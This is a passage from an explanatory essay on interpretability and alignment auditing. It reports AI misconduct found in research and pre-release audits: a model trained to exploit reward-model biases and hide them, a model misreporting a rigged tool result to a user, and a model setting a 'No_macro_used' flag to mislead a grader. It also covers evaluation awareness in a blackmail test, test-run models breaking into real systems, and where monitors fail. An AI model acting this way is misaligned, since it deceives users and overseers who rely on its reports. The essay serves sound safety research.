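The 7-billion-parameter model had learned some of the answers but couldn't turn them into letters, so a study of the smaller models would have found no mechanism for this step. Lieberum and colleagues think the ability appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text, not because the step is hard to learn.

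A transformer's score for each possible next token is, apart from a scaling factor, the sum of what every attention head and every layer of neurons adds, so the direct contribution of each of Chinchilla's roughly 5,200 such parts can be measured in one run. Of these, 45 parts (32 heads and 13 layers of neurons) supplied 80% of the positive contributions to the right letter. To check this, the researchers ran the model on one question but replaced the outputs of those 45 parts with their outputs on a question with a different answer. Chinchilla then mostly gave the second question's letter.

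Some heads attend to the right letter and copy it to the output. Other heads bring them information from the text of the right answer. A head's attention depends on comparing its query, a list of numbers representing what to attend to, with a similar list, called a key, at each earlier token. Lieberum and colleagues reduced the parts of these lists that vary between questions to three dimensions, with no loss of performance on ordinary questions. They guessed that the three dimensions represented "Nth item in a list".

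If the heads tracked only an answer's position in the list, the labels shouldn't matter. Replacing line breaks with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference, nor did removing the introductory sentence. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. Chinchilla itself did badly with the labels 1 to 4, so that test was not very informative. The heads seem to rely on both general list position and something specific to the letters A to D. "Nth item in a list" is a lossy explanation because it leaves out the second part, and testing only on ordinary questions would not reveal the omission.

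Lieberum and colleagues say that identifying and classifying parts is very labour-intensive. In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott say that the work took months, and they take the drop in performance as a sign that other parts of the model must be involved. The criticism about time and labour is fair. The study was also narrow, since it mainly mapped the end of the circuit and didn't address how Chinchilla determines which answer is right. But its basic tools worked on a model hundreds of times larger than the ones researchers had usually studied, and the experiments with changed labels showed where the explanation failed.

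### Automating the search

Automated circuit discovery reduces this labour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced the Automatic Circuit Discovery algorithm (ACDC), which deletes connections that barely affect a score, usually the difference between the full model's output probabilities and the circuit's. ACDC deletes a connection by replacing the value passing along it with the value from a corrupted prompt. For the task with years, the corrupted prompt changes the last two digits of the starting year to 01, so that almost any later year would fit.

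On the task with years, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand. It tends to miss parts that work against the right answer, and its results depend heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts and score. It also shows only how the parts are connected. As *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes, a person still has to work out what they do.

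That paper also says that ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every connection. Each part can connect to every later one, so the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of parts. Chinchilla has about 40 million connections, 1,200 times as many as GPT-2 small when counted the same way. Each run also takes about 600 times as much computing, so the whole search would take about 700,000 times as much. *PAHQ* (2025), which speeds up ACDC by using less precise numbers, gives no results for the original algorithm even on larger versions of GPT-2, because running it took too much computing.

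Gradient methods avoid the separate runs. A gradient measures how fast the score changes when an activation changes slightly, and one backward pass, the step that computes gradients in training, gives it for every activation at once. The effect of a replacement is then approximately:

effect ≈ (corrupted activation − normal activation) · gradient of the score

Attribution patching needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey. The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the model, though each run takes more compute in a larger one. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied the method to the connections in a circuit.

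The approximation fails where the score isn't linear in the activation. Suppose the score equals the activation up to a maximum of 1, and the activation is 3 in the normal run and 0 in the corrupted one. Replacing the activation lowers the score from 1 to 0, but the score is flat at 3, so the gradient there is zero and the formula predicts no effect. Integrated gradients, a refinement, averages the gradient at several points between the two values. At 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 the gradients are 1, 0 and 0, which average to a third. Multiplying by the change of −3 gives −1, which matches the actual change in the score. Tigges and colleagues used this version for Pythia, though they say that replacing activations one at a time is still more accurate.

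Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle for models of a few billion parameters. The software package *CircuitKIT* (2026) used integrated gradients to score the parts of GPT-2 small in 86 seconds and those of Phi-2 (2.8 billion parameters) in 366 seconds. Even so, *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most circuit discovery in 2026 still used models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer.

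Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, report circuits from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. But their method leaves out attention heads, which made up 32 of the 45 important components in Chinchilla, and they acknowledge that their checks are partly circular. Anthropic's attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku are better evidence that automated tracing can run on a commercial model, though most of the graphs gave no satisfying insight.

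### Carrying a circuit from a small model to a larger one

If corresponding parts did the same jobs in models of every size, researchers could find a circuit in a small model and use it to locate the matching circuit in a large one. Shao and colleagues tried to learn such a correspondence. They scored how important each attention head and layer of neurons in a small model was to a task, then trained a table of weights to convert those scores into scores for a larger model's parts. The training rewarded predictions that preserved the larger model's behaviour when corrupted activations replaced those of the parts predicted to be less important.

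The table shows Shao and colleagues' best results on multiple-choice questions. Higher scores mean that circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour better. Shao and colleagues divide the converted circuit's score by the score from a direct search on the larger model, which gives 50% for the step from 1 to 8 billion parameters in Llama-3. But an untrained table already scores between 0.25 and 0.28, so the last column subtracts this baseline from both scores before dividing.

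| Models (billions of parameters) | Converted circuit | Direct search | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1 to 3 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1 to 8 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3 to 8 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 to 3 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 to 3 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

The small model's circuit was as good as a direct search only where the direct search did poorly. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama it recovered at most about a third of the gain, and on Qwen very little. Scrambling the small models' scores made the results worse on most tasks, so the small models contain some information about where to look. Shao and colleagues suggest that gradient methods give cleaner circuits in smaller models, which would explain why a converted circuit sometimes beats a direct search. Their multiple-choice results don't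 fit this explanation, because direct search did much better on the 8-billion-parameter Llama than on the 3-billion one.

### Planning a rhyme at two sizes

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, plans ahead when it writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model represents possible rhymes such as "rabbit" before it starts the second line, which then ends with that word. Researchers have since followed up on this finding in a much more capable model.

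Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the autoencoder's explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, which the researchers used to change the model's activation in two ways.

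The first method was steering, which adds the difference between the two reconstructions, as in the experiment with odd and even numbers. About half the time, this made the model end the line with "mouse" or "house". Some of the other lines were garbled, which suggests that the edit didn't give the model a coherent new plan. The old rhyme disappeared only when the added vector was at least half as long as the activation, which is a large change.

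The second way was to replace the activation with the reconstruction of the edited explanation, scaled to the original length. This is a harder test because everything the text leaves out is lost, whereas steering keeps the original activation and cancels errors that the two reconstructions share. Replacement had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but in Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse".

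Opus 4.6, like Haiku, seems to plan rhymes. Researchers could read the plan in both models but could control it reliably only in Haiku, the smaller one. Size may not be the reason. For Haiku, they used an autoencoder trained on the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had already located the planning. Nobody had located it in Opus, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the plan may matter most at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be poorly reconstructed. Training autoencoders on several layers of Opus would help separate these explanations. Even if one of these autoencoders worked, that would show that researchers have to find the right layer again in each model, which is expensive because the method needs a new pair of language models for each layer.

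### Training models to be interpretable at every size

Developers could avoid some of these problems by building the explanation into the model. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers do this for the whole network, but they require far more computation than ordinary models. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, reports needing much less extra computation for a more limited kind of interpretability.

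*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) describes models with an extra module between the last layer and the output. The module rewrites the final activation as a sum of human-named concepts and a remainder for whatever those concepts don't cover. The score of each possible output token is then exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder. To train the module, the developers built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used an AI model to label over a trillion tokens of text with them.

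One study trained language models over a 1,000-fold range of compute, with and without a module that separates named concepts from a remainder. Some were ordinary language models and others were diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens. The module had a small effect that stayed constant with scale, while all the interpretability measures improved. Larger models predicted the concepts more accurately, separated them from the remainder more cleanly, and relied less on the remainder for their output.

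Madsen and colleagues also checked whether the trends in small models predicted the results for a larger one, Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model. The predicted loss was within 0.11 of the real one, or about a 10% difference in the probability given to the correct token. Three of the four interpretability measures were also close to their predicted values. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models on standard benchmarks, although those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing. The module takes up 4% of its parameters, and the company expects the share to fall below 1% in a frontier-sized model.

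This is the clearest evidence that a kind of interpretability can improve predictably with model size, but it covers only the last step of the computation. Ordinary transformer layers still calculate how active each concept is. If Steerling-8B refused a request, an auditor could see which concepts contributed to the refusal, but would need other tools to find out why those concepts were active. The largest model in the study is several hundred times smaller than the largest open models of 2026, and the approach can't explain models already trained without the module.

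## Tests where the right answer is known

Most of the scores so far measure how much of a network an explanation keeps, but not whether it keeps the part someone needs. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. One is 10 or −10, depending on the topic of a request, and the other is 1 if the request is harmful and −1 if it isn't. If all four combinations are equally common, a reconstruction that gets the topic right and always gives 0 for harm explains 99% of the variance, but it can't be used to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

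Researchers need questions with known answers to catch losses like this. They can label a set of texts in advance, compare a simplified network with the original on new inputs, or plant an objective in a model and see whether an auditor finds it.

### Sparse autoencoders against linear classifiers

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful requests. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A probe takes little compute to train, but it needs labelled examples.

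The activations came from Gemma 2 9B, which has about nine billion parameters. The 4,046 training examples included harmful requests with jailbreaks attached and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a question about how many words a dangerous prompt contains. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and ways of making harmless requests look harmful that were not in the training set. A classifier that had learned only surface features of the training examples would do badly on these.

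Smith and colleagues found that an ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on new kinds of request. They had thought a classifier using a few meaningful autoencoder features might have an advantage, because it has less room to learn accidental patterns than a probe that uses every number in the activation. A single feature couldn't separate even the training examples. About 20 features together could, and they also worked on fresh requests of the same kind, but they did clearly worse on the new kinds. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap with the ordinary probe.

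The limit of 20 features was only part of the problem. Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions, and it did significantly worse on the new kinds of request than one trained on the original activations. The reconstructions had therefore lost information about harmful intent. The model may represent harmful intent as a mixture of many concepts, which a probe can combine, or as a single concept that the autoencoder failed to learn. The experiment doesn't show which is true, but in either case someone monitoring for harmful requests would do worse with the autoencoder.

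The features did help with checking the data, by showing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. A probe could have used these differences as a shortcut. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results on such tasks with simple methods that don't use autoencoders, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that probes built on autoencoder features did not consistently beat other probes even in difficult conditions.

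After these results, Smith and colleagues made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept autoencoders as a tool for investigating unexplained failures. The comparison favours probes in one respect, because the researchers chose what the probe should detect. An autoencoder might still reveal a problem that nobody had thought to label.

### Simplified models on new kinds of data

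The autoencoder features did worst on unfamiliar requests. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, had already found a similar weakness in much smaller networks. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of matched brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. When the next bracket is a closing one, the network has to predict its type, so after "( [ ] {" it should predict "}". The trained networks were almost perfect, even on unseen arrangements of opening and closing brackets, but they were right about 75% of the time on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

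An attention head in the second layer finds the opening bracket that still needs closing by comparing the query vector at the current position with the key vectors at earlier ones. Friedman and colleagues reduced these vectors to their few most important directions, calculated from 1,000 training strings. With only four dimensions left, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original still did almost perfectly, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from the original's, so a researcher who relied on the simplified network would have predicted failures that don't happen.

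Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. The head already gives almost all its attention to one bracket, so Friedman and colleagues made it attend only to that bracket. This version matched the original closely except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. That error is more dangerous in safety work, because the explanation makes the model look more reliable than it is.

They repeated the experiment with larger models trained to predict the next character in Java functions, then tested them on more deeply nested Java and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models again matched the originals less well on the unfamiliar code. The gap tended to be larger when a prediction depended on using one feature precisely, and smaller when many nearby clues contributed.

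These results support only part of the sceptics' argument that compression loses edge cases. The head with all its attention on one bracket fits the argument, since the simpler rule leaves out cases where the real network fails. In the four-dimensional version, however, the original network handled the new arrangements about as well as the familiar ones, so they weren't edge cases for it. The simplification had discarded something the network needed to generalise. A lossy explanation can therefore fail on ordinary inputs if they differ from the ones researchers used to build it.

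Anyone can detect such errors by running both versions on new data, if they think of the right kind of data. OpenAI's explanation of its bracket circuit passed such a test, while the three-dimensional account of Chinchilla's multiple-choice heads partly failed one. The Chinchilla failure and the harmful-intent result suggest that the problem isn't confined to toy networks, although each study covers a single task.

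### Finding a hidden motive

An auditor often has no labelled examples and doesn't know what kind of problem to look for. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test of this harder job, using a model that was deliberately given a hidden objective.

Developers often train language models using a reward model, which scores their answers and can have blind spots. The target of the audit was a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose training text included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, while others were harmful, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. It also picked up biases on the list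 that it hadn't been trained to act on, which is good evidence that it had a single motive, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing this, and three found the motive.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model of this kind to test natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English. Their auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original test. The agent could talk to the target and, in different versions of the test, use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or a search tool for the target's training data. To succeed, its report had to do more than list the target's odd behaviours. It had to establish that the target knew these behaviours exploited documented biases of reward models.

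The table shows how much the tools helped. Anthropic gives the success rates for agents without training data.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the natural language autoencoder | Effect of the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Raised success from under 3% to between 12% and 15% | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining text only, which included the invented documents | No gain, because search alone worked well | No reliable gain |
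| All training data | Raised success | No reliable gain |

In a typical successful run without training data, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and then read explanations of the target's activations across the answer. Some explanations described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder had features for particular biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. An auditor using those features could describe the individual biases accurately and still miss what caused them.

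Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both tools on generic text that didn't include the invented documents. But the verbalizer, which writes the explanations, started as a copy of the target, so its weights already held some knowledge of the Oxford study. Some of the explanations could therefore draw on that knowledge as well as on the activation. The setup is still fair, because an auditor of a real model could make the same kind of copy.

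The English explanations did little to help agents find more individual biases. They mostly helped agents connect a bias they had already noticed to the motive behind it.

The results also depended on the layer at which the tools were trained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a layer just before the middle of the network, where Lindsey and colleagues had previously found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Someone auditing a real model would have no earlier study to identify the right layer, so the reported success rate is probably optimistic.

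Developers can partly make up for a low success rate of 12% to 15% by running an agent many times. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, ten runs would include at least one success about 75% of the time. Someone would then have to recognise the right report among the wrong ones. The success rate also depends on the grading rules. After checking 22 reports by hand, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed an earlier set of rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. The change seems reasonable, but it favours tools that read internals.

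The earlier rules came from a project in which Anthropic first gave this audit to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Agents tended to fixate on their first hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning.

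Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the sparse autoencoder in that test helped when researchers had trained it on the same data as the target, including the invented documents. When they trained it on other text, the agents failed. The autoencoder may therefore have worked as a search engine for incriminating documents. A real problem might not appear in any single document, because a model can also infer something from hints scattered across its training data. This makes the 2026 result more useful even though its success rate is no higher. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the agents differed.

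The 2026 agents that could search only the pretraining text did better than those that could search all the data. Agents that had the later training data usually assumed that the problem started there and mostly searched in the wrong place.

### Planted and natural behaviours

Researchers know the cause of a planted behaviour, but planting it may also make it easier to find. Training a model intensively on one odd behaviour can leave the subject of that behaviour in its activations even on unrelated prompts. An auditor then only has to look for active concepts that don't appear in the conversation. Something similar may have made the hidden motive easier to find, because the explanations sometimes named the Oxford study even on general prompts, such as a question about the model's hidden goal.

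Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method used to plant a behaviour in a model affects how easily interpretability tools find it. They trained 61 small models, with about a billion parameters each, to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that read activations still found the quirk far more easily in some models than in others. No training method consistently produced the easiest models to read across quirks, tools and model designs.

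Two results suggest that the usual tests are too easy. One training method mixed the quirk into the data for a normal stage of the model's training, which is closer to how a real problem might arise, and it often produced models that were harder to interpret. The researchers also trained 96 models to imitate the quirky ones, and these were generally much harder still. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had agents audit 56 models with planted behaviours and likewise found that success depended heavily on the training method. Their agent did best with tools that don't look inside the model. A tool's score on a single planted behaviour may therefore depend as much on how the behaviour was planted as on the tool.

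Other researchers have tested the tools on behaviours that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent look for anything unexpected in a model's answers, mostly to prompts from real user conversations. The agent then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B said that a short function returned random whole numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers when the function's two parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

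Each edit to a prompt tests whether that edit changes the behaviour, and the answer is measured. The answer was "yes" if the edit moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it moved it by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the answers from the transcript, either alone or with the help of an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

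None of the tools helped the predictor. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, Karvonen and colleagues measured how often it would rate a randomly chosen question whose answer was "yes" above one whose answer was "no". Guessing gives 0.5. Across the settings they tried, the tools changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004, which could all be due to chance. The tools also didn't help on Qwen3-8B, or when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

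The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that mattered, but an agent could already see both in the transcript. The agent lacked the connection between them, and explanations from the natural language autoencoder contained an explicit causal claim for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour. The output still helped in some cases. For the random-number function, it mentioned a number "between min and max", which pointed to the parameter names. In other cases it misled the agent, and the gains and losses cancelled out.

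Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend their autoencoder mainly for suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model could do that without it. They described four behaviours that the autoencoder had helped to explain, leaving out the causes, and asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses. For each behaviour, the cause that the autoencoder had pointed to was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts, and it was usually the first. Those four successes are therefore less impressive than they looked, though the autoencoder may still be useful for finding hypotheses, since somebody has to notice the behaviour first.

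The test has limits that favour the sceptics. It includes only behaviours that a change to the prompt can explain, and most are simple, such as a coding mistake. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may be represented more clearly inside the model. The target models were also far smaller than the strongest models of 2026. The predictor could only read activations, because changing them or the prompt would come close to revealing the answer. An auditor can change both, and a full investigation with edited prompts cost about $2 in AI agent fees. The tools are most valuable where no clean edit exists, such as in finding out whether a model privately suspected it was being tested, but in those cases researchers have no measured answer to check them against.

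## Use in safety audits before release

Auditors examining a model before release have no planted answer to check against, so they have to confirm a tool's findings in other ways, such as changing the prompt, tracing the computation with a second tool or searching the training data. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and the later Claude Mythos Preview. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe three cases in enough detail to judge how much of each explanation the auditors confirmed.

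### Replies in the wrong language

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one example, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The explanations mentioned Russian at tokens before "vodka", which suggested that the model had already taken the user for a native Russian speaker.

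The auditors replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. They then took five transcripts, in each of which the model switched to a different language, and counted how often the explanations mentioned each language. The explanations mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model wrote in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. Autoencoders often invent details, but random invention would not keep producing the right language.

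Because the model settled on a language before the prompt contained any plausible cue, the auditors suspected faulty training data, perhaps examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess a user's "real" language from tiny hints. The auditors later found training data of this kind.

This is good confirmation, because the auditors predicted something outside the model that might not have existed. It is less certain how much of the behaviour the faulty data caused. Training the model without that data and counting the switches would test this directly. All five transcripts contained a switch, so they also don't show how often the model formed the same idea about a user but still replied in English. Neither gap matters much for the repair, since the examples were wrong whatever their effect.

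The auditors never learned how the network turned a guess about the user into a choice of language, and they didn't need to. They used the explanations similarly to investigate a fault they called answer thrashing, in which Opus 4.6 kept writing a wrong answer, such as 48, when its own calculations gave 24. They already suspected that the model had memorised wrong answers to maths problems, and they report that the explanations helped trace the fault to the training data.

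### A tool result that the model ignored

Automated tests during the Opus 4.6 audit showed that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output when it was surprising. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user and included an instruction to report accurately. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. This misled the user about what the tool had returned, which would be a serious fault if the tool had been checking the model's own code.

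The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 while processing the question and then relied on that remembered answer. The auditors checked this with attribution graphs. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original problem. In its reply, the model drew on both the remembered answer and the tool's result, but more on the remembered one.

The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the conflict as it answered and had not planned to deceive anyone. The graphs can't confirm this interpretation, because they show which number determined the answer but not whether the model deliberately left out the conflict. The lack of earlier references to deception is only weak evidence for it, since these explanations often omit information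 that the activations contain. The auditors therefore confirmed the account of the arithmetic but left open whether the model was being dishonest.

### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

In a training task, Mythos Preview had to write a script without using macros. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true at the top of the script. Nothing the model wrote explained why. The explanations of its activations described reasoning about a presumed grader and an intent to mislead it with the variable.

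Anyone could see from the script that the variable was false. The explanations added a motive, which is the least certain part of the three cases. The researchers studied such reasoning further in the experiment with odd and even numbers, but that experiment used a different model, Opus 4.6, in an artificial setup, so it doesn't confirm the motive in the macro case.

A careful reader of the script might have guessed the motive without any tool, as Claude models often did for other behaviours in tests by Karvonen and colleagues. The verbalizer began as a copy of Mythos Preview, so it could have made the same guess from an activation that encoded only a false statement about macros.

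### Measuring unspoken awareness of a test

Many safety tests put a model in an invented situation where it could do something dangerous. If the model recognises the situation as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would act in real use. Auditors can count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but it may recognise one without mentioning it.

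In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to do so and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but an explanation of its activations contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure signs of test awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and generated an explanation for each. They flagged a transcript if a second language model, acting as a grader, judged that at least one explanation showed awareness of a test. The grader had to separate explanations that mention a test from those that only describe the format of a question, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

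They ran this on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, and on ordinary use for comparison. The table combines some of their results with figures from Anthropic's summary of the work.

| Transcripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal coding sessions | 4% (2 of 50) |
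| Ordinary conversations on Claude.ai | under 1% |

The share flagged was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The 5% threshold comes from the internal coding sessions, where 2 of 50 were flagged. It is rough, because that count is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations, so an explanation could mention evaluations even if the model did not suspect it was being tested.

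Flagging a transcript whenever the grader flags one of its explanations could easily produce false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of explanations at random, 78% of transcripts would have at least one flag. But it flagged under 1% of Claude.ai transcripts, so it wrongly flags fewer than about one in 5,000 explanations of ordinary conversations. False alarms of this kind therefore can't account for the 16% and 26%.

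The measurement can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the measurement flagged. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the written suspicion took up only a small part of them. If a suspicion takes up 50 tokens of a 5,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens misses it about 60% of the time. Sampling more tokens would not fully solve the problem, because even tokens right next to the written suspicion had explanations that didn't mention it.

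Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers tested whether the measurement changed when they altered things that should affect it. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. The share flagged was the same or lower for every evaluation, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

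The researchers also steered the model with the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt that didn't. In all six evaluations, adding this vector raised the share flagged and subtracting it lowered the share. The decrease is more informative than the increase, because it suggests that something like this concept was already present and causing the flags, whereas the increase may only show that the verbalizer detected the concept the researchers had added.

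Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the measurement as a way to compare evaluations. A flagged share of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. It also doesn't show how awareness changes behaviour, and the direction of that change isn't obvious. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The difference may depend partly on what a model thinks the test is about.

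### Finding a problem and ruling one out

In the language case, one true theme was enough to lead auditors to the problem, even among explanations full of false details. Auditors lose time checking a false lead, and an omission does no harm as long as something else points to the problem. But to rule a problem out, auditors have to know that the explanation would have mentioned it, because an explanation that omits a problem looks the same as one from a model without it.

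Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden motive. Suppose also that each run of an agent has a 13% chance of finding a motive that exists, which is about the success rate in the hidden-motive experiment, and never raises a false alarm. One run that finds nothing lowers the chance of a hidden motive to 8.8%. Ten such runs lower it to 2.7% if they are independent.

Repeated runs of the same tool would not be independent, because they share its blind spots. If the tool can't express half of the motives the model might have, no number of runs will bring the estimate below about 5%. A backdoor trigger that the model can't put into words would be one such blind spot. Auditors can reduce the risk by combining tools that lose different information, as they did with the tool result of 492, but they need to know that the tools' blind spots don't overlap.

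Ruling out a problem takes a lot of work even when auditors can examine everything the model wrote. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which a faulty setup gave Claude models access to the open internet and they broke into real systems. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, then later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Staff then searched 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. They found no other incidents as serious. However, the search looked for actions that leave records, and a motive that the model hasn't acted on may not leave any.

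Developers have hoped that interpretability would fill this gap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that jailbreaks can only be found by trial, and that looking inside models might let developers block all of them systematically. None of the audit cases required interpretability to do that.

### What outside reviewers concluded

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work in ways that lead to catastrophe. Anthropic claimed that its alignment tests, which included interpretability investigations, had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals in the model, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from these tests. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR agreed with the first claim and marked the second as "Uncertain".

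METR had several reasons for the doubt. Anthropic's assessment had missed some low-severity misbehaviour, so it could have missed other misbehaviour too. Opus 4.6 could probably recognise artificial scenarios, including ones generated afresh for each run. Evidence about its ability to conceal its reasoning was limited, because Anthropic had not used strong methods such as training the model to do so. Anthropic also hadn't specified how much misbehaviour would count as a sign of dangerous goals, so it is hard to tell what result would have changed its conclusion.

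METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, though not negligible. It would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It also recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness.

By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers Mythos 5 and other models, was making a similar argument about undiscovered problems. It concludes that severe, unknown misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, the training processes used for these models, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that misalignment limited to particular contexts may be harder to find than it expects.

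In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it tested the reasoning and did not repeat the measurements. But its main criticism, that the methods might give the same reassuring result whether or not a problem existed, would apply to any audit that depends on lossy explanations.

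### Changes of aim at the laboratories

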